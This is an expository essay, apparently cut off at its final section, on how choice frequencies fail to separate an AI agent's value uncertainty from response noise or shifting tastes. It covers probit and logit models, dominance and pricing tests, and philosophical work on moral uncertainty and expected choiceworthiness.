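# Telling value uncertainty apart from random choice noise in AI agents

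## Why choice frequencies alone cannot tell an unsure agent from a noisy one

Stochastic choice means choosing differently when the same options come up again. People, animals and AI systems all do this. Economists and psychologists have built models of it for about a century, mostly to infer what a chooser values from a record of its choices. The record is often just a frequency, such as an agent choosing A over B 76% of the time.

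Quite different agents can produce that number. An agent may not know how much A is worth to it, its tastes may change from day to day, or it may know exactly what it wants and make mistakes in getting it. The difference matters for AI safety because an agent that is unsure of its own values has a reason to let a better-informed human overrule it or switch it off. An agent that knows its values but sometimes makes mistakes has a different and weaker reason, since it could use help only with the mistakes. A developer who has only the frequencies cannot tell which kind of agent training has produced.

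### Uncertainty without randomness

Theories of choice start from utility, a number for how much an agent values an outcome by its own standard. When an option could lead to several outcomes, the agent multiplies the utility of each by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected value, and an expected-value maximiser takes the option with the highest one. (Writers on gambles for money usually keep "expected value" for the average payout in money, and say "expected utility" once the gambler's attitude to risk comes in.)

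The same calculation applies when an agent is unsure how much a single outcome is worth by its own standard. This is value uncertainty, and the agent represents it with probabilities over the possible values. Suppose the agent thinks A is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. Its expected value for A is 1, so it chooses A over B if it is certain that B is worth 0.

If the agent faces the same choice again without learning anything new, the average is still 1, so it takes A again, and it will do so even the thousandth time. However uncertain the agent is about A, that uncertainty affects its decision only through the average, which stays the same until the agent gets new information. Value uncertainty by itself therefore produces no randomness, exact ties aside.

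If an agent's choices vary, something behind them must vary too. For an unsure agent, it is information. The agent gets a clue before each choice and updates its estimate of the value, sometimes enough to change its decision. With fluctuating tastes, the value itself changes from one choice to the next, and the agent knows the current value when it chooses. With response noise, the value stays fixed, but a random error, such as a lapse of attention or a slip in calculation, can make the agent pick something other than what it values most.

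### Three agents that each pick A 76% of the time

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between option A, such as trying a new restaurant, and option B, such as eating at home. A is worth 1 on average, and B is worth 0. Each choice involves a different restaurant.

The unsure agent starts with a normal (bell-shaped) belief about the worth of any such restaurant, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the restaurants' actual worth follows the same distribution. Before choosing, the agent reads one review, which gives the true worth plus an error with standard deviation 2. Because the belief and the review are equally reliable, the agent's best estimate is halfway between 1 and the review's figure. These figures vary across restaurants because the restaurants differ (variance 4) and the reviewers err (variance 4), so their standard deviation is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Averaging each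 figure with 1 halves this spread, so across restaurants the agent's updated estimates have mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41.

It takes A whenever this estimate is above 0. The estimate is normally distributed with a mean 1/1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations above 0, so the agent takes A 76% of the time.

The fluctuating agent needs no reviews because it always knows how it feels tonight. Its taste for restaurants changes from evening to evening, following a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41, and it stays at home when that value is below 0. The noisy agent knows that every restaurant is worth exactly 1 to it, but it chooses with a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. It stays at home when the error is below −1, which happens just as often.

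| Agent | What varies between choices | What it knows when it chooses | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Its estimate of A (mean 1, spread 1.41) | An estimate that may still be off, with spread 1.41 | 76% |
| Fluctuating | The value of A (mean 1, spread 1.41) | The current value, exactly | 76% |
| Noisy | The error in choosing (mean 0, spread 1.41) | That A is worth 1 | 76% |

More data of the same kind would not help. With a million choices, we could estimate the share to within a fraction of a percentage point, but all three agents would still fit it perfectly.

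The unsure agent's choices vary because it learns from reviews, so the amount of variation measures how much it has learned and is a poor guide to how much it still does not know. Its choices look more erratic as the reviews become more accurate. It would pick A every time if the reviews were worthless and 87% of the time with a review error of 4. The share is 76% with the actual error of 2, and would fall to 69% with perfect reviews.

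Agents can also show the same 76% share while differing in how unsure they remain when they choose. An agent that began with a standard deviation of 1.41 and then learned the exact worth of each restaurant would show this share with no doubt left. An agent that began with a standard deviation of 4 and read very unreliable reviews, with an error of 10.6, would show it too, but its standard deviation would still be 3.74 when it chose.

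### From frequencies to values: probit and logit

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the calculation above in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, as a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a specimen. He supposed that each look at a specimen produces a momentary impression, and that a specimen's impressions scatter around a typical value, its scale value. He called the standard deviation of these impressions the discriminal dispersion. In his model, a judge comparing two specimens chooses the one that makes the better impression at that moment.

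If the impressions follow normal distributions, so does the difference between them. Its mean is the difference between the scale values, S₁ − S₂. Its standard deviation is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two dispersions and r is the correlation between the impressions. The judge prefers the first specimen when the difference comes out positive, which happens with probability

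P(1 over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂)/σ).

This is the probit formula, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0.71 standard deviations into 76%. Thurstone used it in reverse, converting the observed share of choices into a number of standard deviations to get the distance between the specimens. It is a random utility model, in which each option's utility is drawn from a distribution and the option with the highest draw is chosen. All three agents in the restaurant example choose this way, and the formula has no term for why the draws differ.

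The main alternative came from the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Luce began with an axiom about choice itself and made no mention of impressions: the odds of picking A over B should not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that the agent picks A from a pair with a probability equal to A's share of the total weight. Writing the weight as an exponential of utility gives the logit formula,

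P(A over B) = e^(λU(A)) / (e^(λU(A)) + e^(λU(B))).

λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the agent picks either option with equal probability, and as λ grows it gets closer to always picking the better one. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden showed that this formula, like Thurstone's, can be derived from random errors in utility. If each option's utility includes an independent error drawn from the type I extreme value distribution (a skewed bell curve), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution and the choice probabilities are exactly logit.

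The logit and probit formulas are hard to tell apart in practice. A logit agent with λ = 1.15 picks A 76% of the time when A's utility is higher by 1. If a probit agent picks A at the same rate, doubling the utility gap raises the rate to 91% for the logit agent and 92% for the probit agent. Researchers mostly choose between the formulas for convenience.

### Only the ratio comes out

In Thurstone's formula, the utility gap appears only divided by σ, and in the logit it appears only multiplied by λ. An agent for which A is worth 10 more than the alternative, and whose error has a spread of 14.1, picks A 76% of the time. So does an agent for which A is worth 0.1 more and whose error has a spread of 0.141. A kind of data identifies a quantity in a model if an unlimited amount of that data would determine the quantity. Choice frequencies identify the ratio of the value difference to the spread,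 here 0.71, but not either one separately.

Analysts usually handle this by setting the spread to 1 and reporting values in units of it. That is harmless as long as the spread is the same for every comparison. For example, if a third option C beats B 92% of the time, and the spread is the same as for A, then C's value is twice as far above B's as A's is. That conclusion doesn't follow if the spread may differ.

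Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, shows that differences people notice equally often need not be equal. In its example, the dispersion of judges' impressions is 1.5 times as large for specimen B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B stands above A by A's dispersion, and C stands above B by B's dispersion. Judges should then prefer B to A in 71% of cases, and C to B just as often, although the second gap is 1.5 times the first.

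The same applies when comparing two agents, or one agent before and after training. Suppose an AI system picked A over B 76% of the time before training and 92% of the time after. It may have come to value A twice as much, or its error may have halved. If the system is unsure, it might instead be reading worse reviews. Researchers who use the same formulas to fit utilities to language models' choices face this ambiguity too.

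### What dominated options add

One option dominates another when it is at least as good under any reasonable preferences and better in some respect. For anyone who likes money, 3,850 kroner for certain dominates 2,000 kroner for certain. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used such pairs in the 1990s to compare models of error, because the models make sharply different predictions about them.

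The three agents no longer share a choice frequency when each chooses between a restaurant and the same restaurant with a voucher worth 0.1. The fluctuating agent's taste for restaurants that night affects both options equally, so it always takes the voucher. The unsure agent does too, because its estimate of the restaurant's value also applies to both options. The noisy agent turns down the voucher 47% of the time, because its error has a standard deviation of 1.41, which is much larger than the 0.1 gap.

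Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, note that a model with only response noise implies far more violations of obvious dominance than experimenters usually observe. A model with only varying preferences implies none, but experimenters do observe some. A response error is therefore the natural explanation when someone picks a dominated option, since no taste or honest estimate would justify it.

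The absence of violations is weaker evidence. The 47% figure assumes that errors are as large for easy comparisons as for hard ones, but an agent might well check its work only when the comparison is easy and guess otherwise. Such an agent would pass every transparent test and still choose noisily between A and B. Violations can also occur without choice noise, because an unsure agent that fails to recognise the two restaurants as one and reads a separate review of each will sometimes turn down the voucher.

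A standard fix for models of varying preferences is to add a small "tremble". In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018), Apesteguia and Ballester model an agent that usually chooses by its current preferences but, with a small probability, does the reverse. They fitted the model to 7,928 choices between gambles by 253 Danish adults, from an earlier field experiment in which a few of the pairs contained a dominated option. They estimated the tremble probability at about 5%.

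Apesteguia and Ballester's main result concerns where the noise enters when the options are risky. They use a common family of utility functions with one parameter for risk aversion. An agent choosing between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1 then prefers the gamble only if its risk aversion is below 0.19, so more risk aversion should mean fewer gambles. With logit errors on the utilities (and λ = 1), an agent with risk aversion 0 takes the gamble 87% of the time, and the share falls to 22% at a risk aversion of 0.75. But it then rises to 33% at 2 and 44% at 5.

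This is another case of the scale problem. As the risk-aversion parameter grows, this family of functions pushes the utilities of both options towards zero, while the noise stays the same size. The difference between the utilities becomes small relative to the noise, so an extremely cautious agent chooses each option about half the time. The same choice share can then fit two very different levels of risk aversion, and an analyst cannot recover risk aversion above a certain level. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither dominates, under the two families of utility functions that economists use most.

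Their remedy is to put the noise on the risk-aversion parameter itself, as if the agent were a little more or less cautious each time. The predicted share of gambles chosen then falls steadily as average risk aversion rises. On the Danish data, estimated average risk aversion is 0.66 with errors on the utilities and 0.75 with a varying parameter. For the most risk-averse fifth of the subjects, the estimates are 1.46 and 1.87. Both models are fitted to the same choices, so these differences come entirely from the assumption about the source of the randomness.

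### When two kinds of noise combine

The dominance evidence suggests that people have both varying preferences and response errors. Bhatia and Loomes show that these do not necessarily cancel out, even when each is symmetric around zero, so the option an agent picks more often may not be the one it typically prefers.

In one example, an agent chooses between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Its utility for x dollars is x raised to the power α, so it is risk averse when α is below 1 and risk seeking when α is above 1. α is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 1.4, and the agent's choices have logit response noise with a precision of 1. At the average α of 0.9, the agent prefers the sure $5, but overall it takes the gamble 53% of the time.

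This happens because the utility differences are lopsided. The sure $5 leads by 0.65 when α drops to 0.4, while the gamble leads by 3.04 when α rises to 1.4. Response noise overturns small leads more easily than large ones, so the agent gambles nearly four times in ten when α is below 1 but takes the sure $5 only a little more than a quarter of the time when α is above 1. Without response noise, only the sign of the lead would matter, and the agent would usually choose the sure $5. It would also usually choose the sure $5 with response noise and a steady α of 0.9. This typically risk-averse agent therefore looks risk seeking only because its α varies and its responses are noisy.

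The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. An agent that is neutral towards risk on average may vary in how it weighs probabilities, sometimes treating an 80% chance as about 62% and sometimes as 90%. Suppose it chooses between an 80% chance of $10 and a sure $8, which have the same expected value. At the low weight, the gamble seems worth about $1.80 less than the sure $8, while at the high weight it seems worth only $1.00 more. With response noise added, the agent mostly takes the sure $8 and looks risk averse. If both probabilities are cut to a quarter, so that the choice is between a 20% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $8, the agent chooses the riskier option more often than the safer one. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect and have long cited it as evidence against expected utility. Bhatia and Loomes get it from an agent whose central preference is expected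 value.

Fitting a full model does not solve the problem if the model allows for only one kind of noise. Bhatia and Loomes simulated agents with both kinds, then estimated α as though it were fixed. The estimates understated the risk aversion of strongly risk-averse agents and made risk-neutral agents and some mildly risk-seeking ones appear risk averse. When the fitted model allowed for both kinds of noise, the estimates were close to the true values.

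Choice frequencies can also misidentify which of two groups is more willing to take risks. In one illustration, a man takes the gamble 53% of the time and a woman 47%. If the man's preferences vary and the woman's do not, those shares correspond to an average α of about 0.9 for the man and 0.95 for the woman, which makes the man more cautious than the woman even though he gambles more often.

In these calculations, α could vary because the agent's tastes change with its mood, or because α is an estimate that the agent revises as it gets evidence. The equations are the same in both cases. Bhatia and Loomes write about preferences, but their warning also applies to an unsure agent. If an agent is still learning its own attitude to risk and also makes random errors, its choices can show a consistent bias that it would reject.

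### Asking for a price as well as a choice

Valuation tasks can avoid the scale problem by asking for a number instead of a choice. The subject states the sure amount of money that would be just as good as a gamble. Because the answers are in dollars, researchers can measure values and their spread separately.

Valuations and choices seem to disagree. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Some researchers concluded from these "preference reversals" that people have no stable preferences to measure, and others that one of the two methods, choosing or pricing, must be biased.

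O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that both conclusions were premature. In their model, each person has one fixed indifference value for a gamble. One random error disturbs that value when the person chooses, and another disturbs it when the person states a price. The two errors may differ in size. If we assume only that each error averages zero, any combination of choice share and valuation share is possible, so no data could count against stable preferences. If each error is also symmetric, the two shares for a single person must fall on the same side of one half.

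The noisy agent in the restaurant example shows how loose that restriction is. Suppose its error in stating a price is only 0.5. It puts A above B 98% of the time when it states prices and 76% when it chooses. The agent has a single value of 1 for A and two error rates, but the gap looks like a conflict between two sets of values.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied the test to 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent projects. In 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when stating prices, consistent with the usual account. But even under the strictest of their simple tests, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones differed from what stable preferences allow by more than chance could explain. Experiments nearly always pool many people, who differ in taste and perhaps in noise, and this further widens the range of results that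 the test counts as consistent with stable preferences.

Sharper tests need choices and prices from the same people, and they must allow for error in the stated prices. Suppose the average person values a gamble at $10, and one person prices it at $14. That price probably includes some upward error, and the person's true value probably lies between $10 and $14, so they should choose $14 in cash over the gamble more than half the time. An analyst who expected an even split would mistake this preference for instability.

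Using linked data and assuming that tastes and errors are all normally distributed, O'Donoghue and colleagues reject stable average preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments. This is strong evidence of some instability, though a wrong assumption about the distributions could also produce a rejection. People were more cautious in their choices in about half of the groups and more cautious in their prices in the other half, so the results don't support the older account of caution.

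Comparing the three agents' prices with their choices separates the noisy agent from the other two, which neither measure could do alone. Suppose each agent prices a restaurant and then, before anything changes, chooses whether to go out. The unsure agent bases both answers on the same review, so it goes out exactly when it has named a price above 0. The fluctuating agent does the same, because it bases both answers on tonight's taste. The noisy agent's price does not predict whether it will go out, provided the errors in its price and its choice are independent. An agent that miscalculated once and used the wrong result for both answers would look like an unsure one.

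That still doesn't separate the unsure agent from the fluctuating agent, and neither did the voucher test. Each agent acts on the figure it holds when it chooses, so both would name the same price and make the same choice, even though the fluctuating agent's figure is correct by definition and the unsure agent's may be badly wrong. The unsure agent might also pay to see a second review, which would be useless to the fluctuating agent because it already knows how it feels tonight. One-off choices between A and B would not reveal this difference, however many were observed.

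## An agent divided between moral theories

An agent can be unsure about value even when it knows all the facts, unlike the unsure agent in the restaurant example, which doesn't know how good tonight's restaurant is. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 to spend on either a pleasant meal out or four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in each case, but she doesn't know whether she ought to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

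Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. It is the clearest case of value uncertainty, because no further review of the restaurant or trial of the nets would settle it. It affects what an agent does only if the agent cares to some degree about acting rightly, because only then does the moral question affect how much an outcome is worth by the agent's own standard.

### Expected choiceworthiness

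MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option, according to a given moral theory. An agent that is unsure which theory is true has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each. The expected choiceworthiness of option A is then

EC(A) = p₁CW₁(A) + p₂CW₂(A) + …,

where p₁ is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A if that theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the agent should choose the option with the highest total, provided that the theories yield meaningful numbers and that these are comparable between theories. Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli had worked on similar approaches since 2000.

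In their main example, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Susan gives Anne the whole vial, Anne will survive with a disability, at half the welfare of a healthy life. If she gives it all to Charlotte, Charlotte will be completely cured. If she splits it, both will survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

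| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is not the best option under either theory, so Susan is certain that it is slightly wrong. It is still the sensible choice, because each alternative has a 50% chance of being gravely wrong.

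MacAskill and colleagues defend this by comparison with ordinary uncertainty. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, yet someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7. They also imagine a diner who is unsure whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If moral and factual doubt called for different decisions, she might have to spend a lot to find out which kind she had before ordering, which seems bizarre.

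### Hedging and paying for advice

Susan is as unsure as an agent can be between two moral theories, but she would still make the same choice every time, as would any unsure agent that learns nothing new. So the spread of a language model's answers to a moral question is at best indirect evidence of moral doubt.

Now consider a doctor who is certain that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing but makes logit errors with the precision used for the restaurants, 1.15. Giving everything to Anne beats splitting by 1, so this doctor gives Anne the whole vial 76% of the time, splits it 24% of the time and almost never gives it all to Charlotte. Another doctor's convictions fluctuate. This doctor gives the whole vial to Anne on days when chimpanzees seem to count for nothing, gives it to Charlotte on days when they seem to count fully, and never splits it. Offering a compromise that is best on neither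 theory can therefore distinguish doubt from both noise and fluctuating convictions, which a choice between two options could not do.

Susan's choice to split the drug can't show whether she is uncertain or holds a settled intermediate view. A doctor who is certain that chimpanzee welfare counts exactly half as much as human welfare gets the same totals as Susan (50, 73.5 and 50) and also always splits the drug. The choice is also little guide to how uncertain Susan is, because she would split the drug at any credence between about 2% and 96% that chimpanzee welfare counts as much as human welfare.

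Unlike the doctor with the middle view, Susan has something to learn. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, written after long reflection, that gives her conclusions about chimpanzees and the reasons for them. If the letter would settle the question, she would reach 75 on average, because she would give the drug to Anne in half the cases (50) and to Charlotte in the other half (100). That is 1.5 more than she gets by splitting the vial. The gain is small because splitting is already almost as good. If she could not split the vial, the gain would be 25.

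The $5 letter is worth nothing to the doctor who is certain that chimpanzees count half, or to someone who already knows which of Susan's two theories is true. MacAskill and colleagues rule out other motives for buying it by supposing that Susan gets no intrinsic value from moral knowledge and will forget the episode afterwards. Paying for moral information therefore indicates doubt in a way that splitting the drug does not.

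### Following a favourite theory

Some agents have moral doubts but do not act on them. One approach, which MacAskill and colleagues call My Favourite Theory, is to do whatever is permissible according to the moral theory one has the highest credence in. The philosopher Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996.

If Susan followed this rule, and her credence that only human welfare matters rose to 51%, she would give Anne the whole vial every time. She would also refuse to buy the letter, since her favourite theory implies that buying it wastes $5. She would then behave just like someone with no doubts. Hedging and paying for advice are therefore evidence of doubt, but their absence is only weak evidence of certainty.

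The rule also has the technical problem that its results depend on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 40% credence in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten and 60% in utilitarianism, which requires it. Under the rule, she should kill. Then she notices that her 60% is split evenly between two slightly different versions of utilitarianism. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, so she should refrain, although nothing that bears on the choice has changed. An observer would see her choice reverse and might attribute this to noise or a change of taste.

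Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, count two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that, if theories are counted this way, a realistic agent has only a tiny credence in any single theory. In their example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. The versions disagree only in rare cases, and all of them favour an equal distribution here. Under the rule, Tracy must still do what utilitarianism requires, even though she has 98% credence in theories that favour the equal distribution.

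Choosing the option most likely to be right would solve Tracy's problem, but it ignores how much is at stake. Someone might be 51% sure that an act is required and that skipping it would be a minor wrong, and 49% sure that the act would be a catastrophe. Under this rule, they should do it. For the same reason, Susan would never split the drug.

### Credence times stakes

If an agent does weigh the stakes, an observer has a different problem. Expected choiceworthiness multiplies the agent's credence in each theory by the values that theory assigns to the options, so the observer can infer only the product from the agent's choices.

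Suppose Alice is again choosing between spending £20 on dinner and spending it on bed nets, and that dinner is better by 3 on a permissive moral theory but worse by 1 on a demanding one. Alice has a credence of only 0.2 in the demanding theory, but she believes that everything matters 8 times as much if it is true. Her total for dinner, relative to the nets, is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 × 1 = 0.8. Her friend Beth has a credence of 2/3 in the demanding theory and puts both theories on the same scale, so her total is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.33. Both choose dinner, and both would buy the nets instead if dinner's lead on the permissive theory fell below 2.

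Alice and Beth will agree about everything else too. Both give the demanding theory twice the weight of the permissive one, since 0.2 × 8 is twice 0.8 for Alice and 2/3 is twice 1/3 for Beth. Alice's totals are always 2.4 times Beth's, but this doesn't affect which option scores highest. If both also made random errors, their error rates would not distinguish them either, because of the scale problem.

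Offering to sell Alice and Beth the answer would not distinguish them, because each would pay a fee of up to 0.67 on the permissive theory's scale to learn which theory is true. This assumes that Alice counts the fee 8 times as heavily on the demanding theory, as she does everything else. But Alice thinks there is a one in five chance that the answer will be the demanding theory, while Beth thinks the chance is two in three. Separating credence from stakes therefore also takes data on later choices, such as choices between menus combined with what the agent then picks from them.

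Philosophers encountered the same problem when they asked whether a claim like "8 times as much" means anything. Many theories measure choiceworthiness only on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. We can compare the sizes of gaps within such a theory, but multiplying all its numbers by 8 and adding a constant describes the theory equally well. Taking an expected value across theories also requires what MacAskill and colleagues call unit-comparability, which means that we can meaningfully say how large a gap on one theory is relative to a gap on another.

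Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) gives an example of how hard it is to compare values across moral theories. Someone divided between utilitarianism and Kantianism could push one person in front of a train to save five. The expected value of pushing depends on how bad letting five people die is if utilitarianism is true, compared with how bad killing one is if Kantianism is true, and neither theory contains that comparison.

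MacAskill and colleagues hold that such comparisons are often meaningful. When they are not, they propose rescaling each theory's choiceworthiness numbers so that all the theories have the same variance. For theories that only rank the options, they use a voting method that awards points by rank. These proposals concern how an agent should decide, so an observer can't assume that the agent follows them. If the comparison is meaningful, there is a fact about whether an agent is like Alice or like Beth, though the agent's choices don't show it. If it is not, an observer could still adopt equal variance as a convention and calculate a credence from the choices, but a different convention would yield a different credence.

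### Whether a desire can hold both numbers

The distinction between credence and stakes assumes that an agent has a separate mental quantity for each, which is doubtful on some views of moral judgement. Expressivists (also called non-cognitivists) hold that a judgement such as "lying is wrong" is closer to a desire than a belief, and that there is no moral fact for it to describe.

Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) argues that this leaves out something familiar. Moral judgements vary in certitude (how confident the person is), importance (how good or bad the person thinks the thing is), and robustness (how stable the confidence is as new information comes in). Makins's *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2021) illustrates the difference between certitude and importance with someone who is equally confident that lying and torture are wrong but thinks torture is much worse.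 A desire has a strength, which can be more or less stable over time. That stability could account for robustness, but strength would have to represent both certitude and importance. If Smith is right, the mind as expressivists describe it contains only the single number that choices reveal.

An expressivist might answer that a moral judgement is a desire to have a desire. The strength of the higher desire would be certitude, and the strength of the desire it aims at would be importance. *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003) reports two objections from Smith. First, the assignment is arbitrary, since one could just as well swap the roles. Second, it gets motivation wrong. Only the higher desire moves the person, so a strong one would always defeat a weak one, regardless of importance. Yet slight confidence in something very important sometimes outweighs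 great confidence in something minor, as it should.

Lenman's own reply brings in a belief about what an improved version of oneself, cleverer and fully informed, would want. To judge that one ought to keep promises is to want to keep them because one believes the improved self would want one to. Importance is how strongly the improved self would want it, and certitude is how sure one is that the improved self would want it at all. The account is expressivist because the person's wish to follow the improved self is itself a desire. On this account, Susan's letter is still useful because it comes from someone closer to her improved self than she is.

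Sepielli, and later Julia Staffel, tried to account for moral uncertainty without treating moral judgments as beliefs. They built on a theory by Mark Schroeder in which judging an act wrong means "being for" blaming people who do it. That involves two attitudes, so the degree of being for can represent certitude while the degree of blame represents importance. This supplies both numbers the expected-value formula needs, but the formula also requires the certitudes to behave like probabilities. If someone is 80% for blaming meat eaters, there has to be a reason why their support for not blaming them should be 20%.

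Makins rejects Smith's premise that desires have only strength and stability. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative parts separately, and people turned out to be capable of feeling strongly both ways about the same thing. A single scale can't distinguish this ambivalence from having no strong feelings, because both score in the middle. Makins proposes that, for an expressivist, moral doubt is this ambivalence, which comes in degrees and is distinct from importance.

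Ambivalence is not a probability, however, and Makins acknowledges that it calls for a different account of how to act. A doctor who is strongly drawn both to Anne's side and to Charlotte's might split the drug as Susan does. But that doctor does not think either pull is mistaken, so it is less clear what they could learn from a letter. Lenman's reply to Smith therefore keeps a question that the agent can get wrong, while the reply based on ambivalence may leave only a conflict to manage. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, also keeps moral uncertainty, and analyses "lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as an expression of it.

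### Desire as belief about the good

An opposite approach ties desire directly to belief. In the simplest version, a rational agent desires something exactly to the extent that it believes the thing is good. The philosopher David Lewis called this "desire as belief" and argued in 1988 that it conflicts with decision theory. Lewis was defending David Hume's view of motivation, on which beliefs and desires are very different kinds of attitude (Bradley and List 2008, *Desire-as-belief revisited*).

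A small example shows the conflict. Let goodness be either 1 or 0. Suppose Alice is 50% likely to give her £20 away and 50% sure that giving it is good, and the two are independent. In the decision theory Lewis used, her desire to give is the average goodness over the cases in which she gives. That average is 0.5, which so far matches her belief that giving is good.

Now Alice learns only that she will give, or that giving is good, or both. This rules out one of four equally likely cases. Giving is good in two of the remaining three, so her belief that it is good rises to 2/3. Her desire stays at 0.5, because both cases in which she gives are still possible and equally likely. Ordinary learning has made her belief and desire differ. If whether she gives and whether giving is good had not been independent at the start, learning that she will give would have changed her belief but not her desire,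 so the two would still have come to differ. Byrne and Hájek point out in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that the argument relies on the widely held assumption that it is rational to update beliefs in this way.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies that the thesis Lewis refuted was unnecessary. A rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. In the example, the expectation is taken over the cases in which Alice gives, so it is 0.5 both before and after she learns the news. Unlike the all-or-nothing version, Broome's version also accounts for stakes, because a small chance of something very good can count for as much as a large chance of something mildly good. Expected choiceworthiness is an expectation of this kind, so Lewis's result does not undermine it.

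Hájek and Pettit (2004) point to another reply to Lewis in *Desire Beyond Belief*. What is good may depend partly on the agent's state of mind. If so, "giving is good" may express a different claim after the agent learns something, and Lewis's comparison would then involve two different claims.

### Whether moral doubt should guide action

An agent could have credences in moral theories and still be right to ignore them. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, holds that what people should do depends on what is actually right, whatever they believe. In one example, Carla wants to sweeten a cake from an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but could contain arsenic. In another, Martha has studied the arguments about meat and concluded, correctly in the example, that eating steak is permissible, though she isn't certain. Carla should leave the bottle alone, but Weatherson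 thinks Martha may eat the steak.

The reason is the motive Martha would need to refuse the steak. Carla would be protecting people from poison. Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner and, by assumption, has no duty to, so she could refuse only out of concern for doing right, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson, following Smith, calls this concern a fetish, because good people care about honesty or their children's welfare and not about rightness as such. If Martha follows this advice, she orders steak every time, as someone without doubts would.

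Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies both that hedging requires such a motive and that the motive is bad. He adds that the quality of people's motives doesn't settle whether moral uncertainty should affect what they do. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a conscientious person cares about both other people's welfare and whether her actions are right, since otherwise discovering that an act was wrong would not lead her to change what she cares about. They also note Weatherson's concession that one may avoid an act because it risks being cowardly or a case of free riding. Someone can be unsure how much cowardice matters relative to other faults, and that uncertainty is enough to require a theory of hedging.

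Harman objects that if people should act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should act on it and is blameless for doing so. Harman denies that a false moral view is an excuse. In one of her cases, a father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he has already taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he must keep the promise, but after hearing speeches about women's proper place, he gives 10% credence to the view that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If that wrong would be more than nine times as bad as breaking the promise, maximizing expected value requires him to refuse. Harman thinks that he should teach her anyway, and that his daughter could rightly resent him if he refused.

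She holds instead that a person's moral credences usually have no bearing on what they should do, though their beliefs about non-moral facts do. In her view, a slaveholder who is 10% sure that beating his slaves is deeply wrong should stop because of what he knows he is doing to them, not because of his 10% credence.

MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse. Susan deserves credit because she has considered all the evidence she could get, which a fanatic has not. Sepielli's *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017) answers Harman by using the credences that a person's evidence supports instead of the ones they actually have. The father's 10% then counts only if the speeches gave him good reason for it. This excludes badly founded doubts, but a small, well-founded credence can still decide the matter if the stakes are large enough. The theories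 themselves may not determine how large the stakes are.

Hedden (2016) argues in *Does mite make right?* that moral ignorance is fundamentally different from factual ignorance. Facts about the world may be inaccessible even in principle, whereas moral truths are accessible in principle, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. The bet on π is a good answer to this argument. Anyone could in principle work out the thousandth digit, but a person who has to bet before doing so still needs to know what to pay, and 10 cents is a reasonable price.

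## Choosing a menu before choosing from it

An observer who sees only one-off choices cannot tell Alice from Beth when the options are dinner and bed nets, or an unsure agent from a noisy one when the options are a restaurant and home. The observer can learn more if the agent first chooses which options it will have later. Economists call such a set of options a menu.

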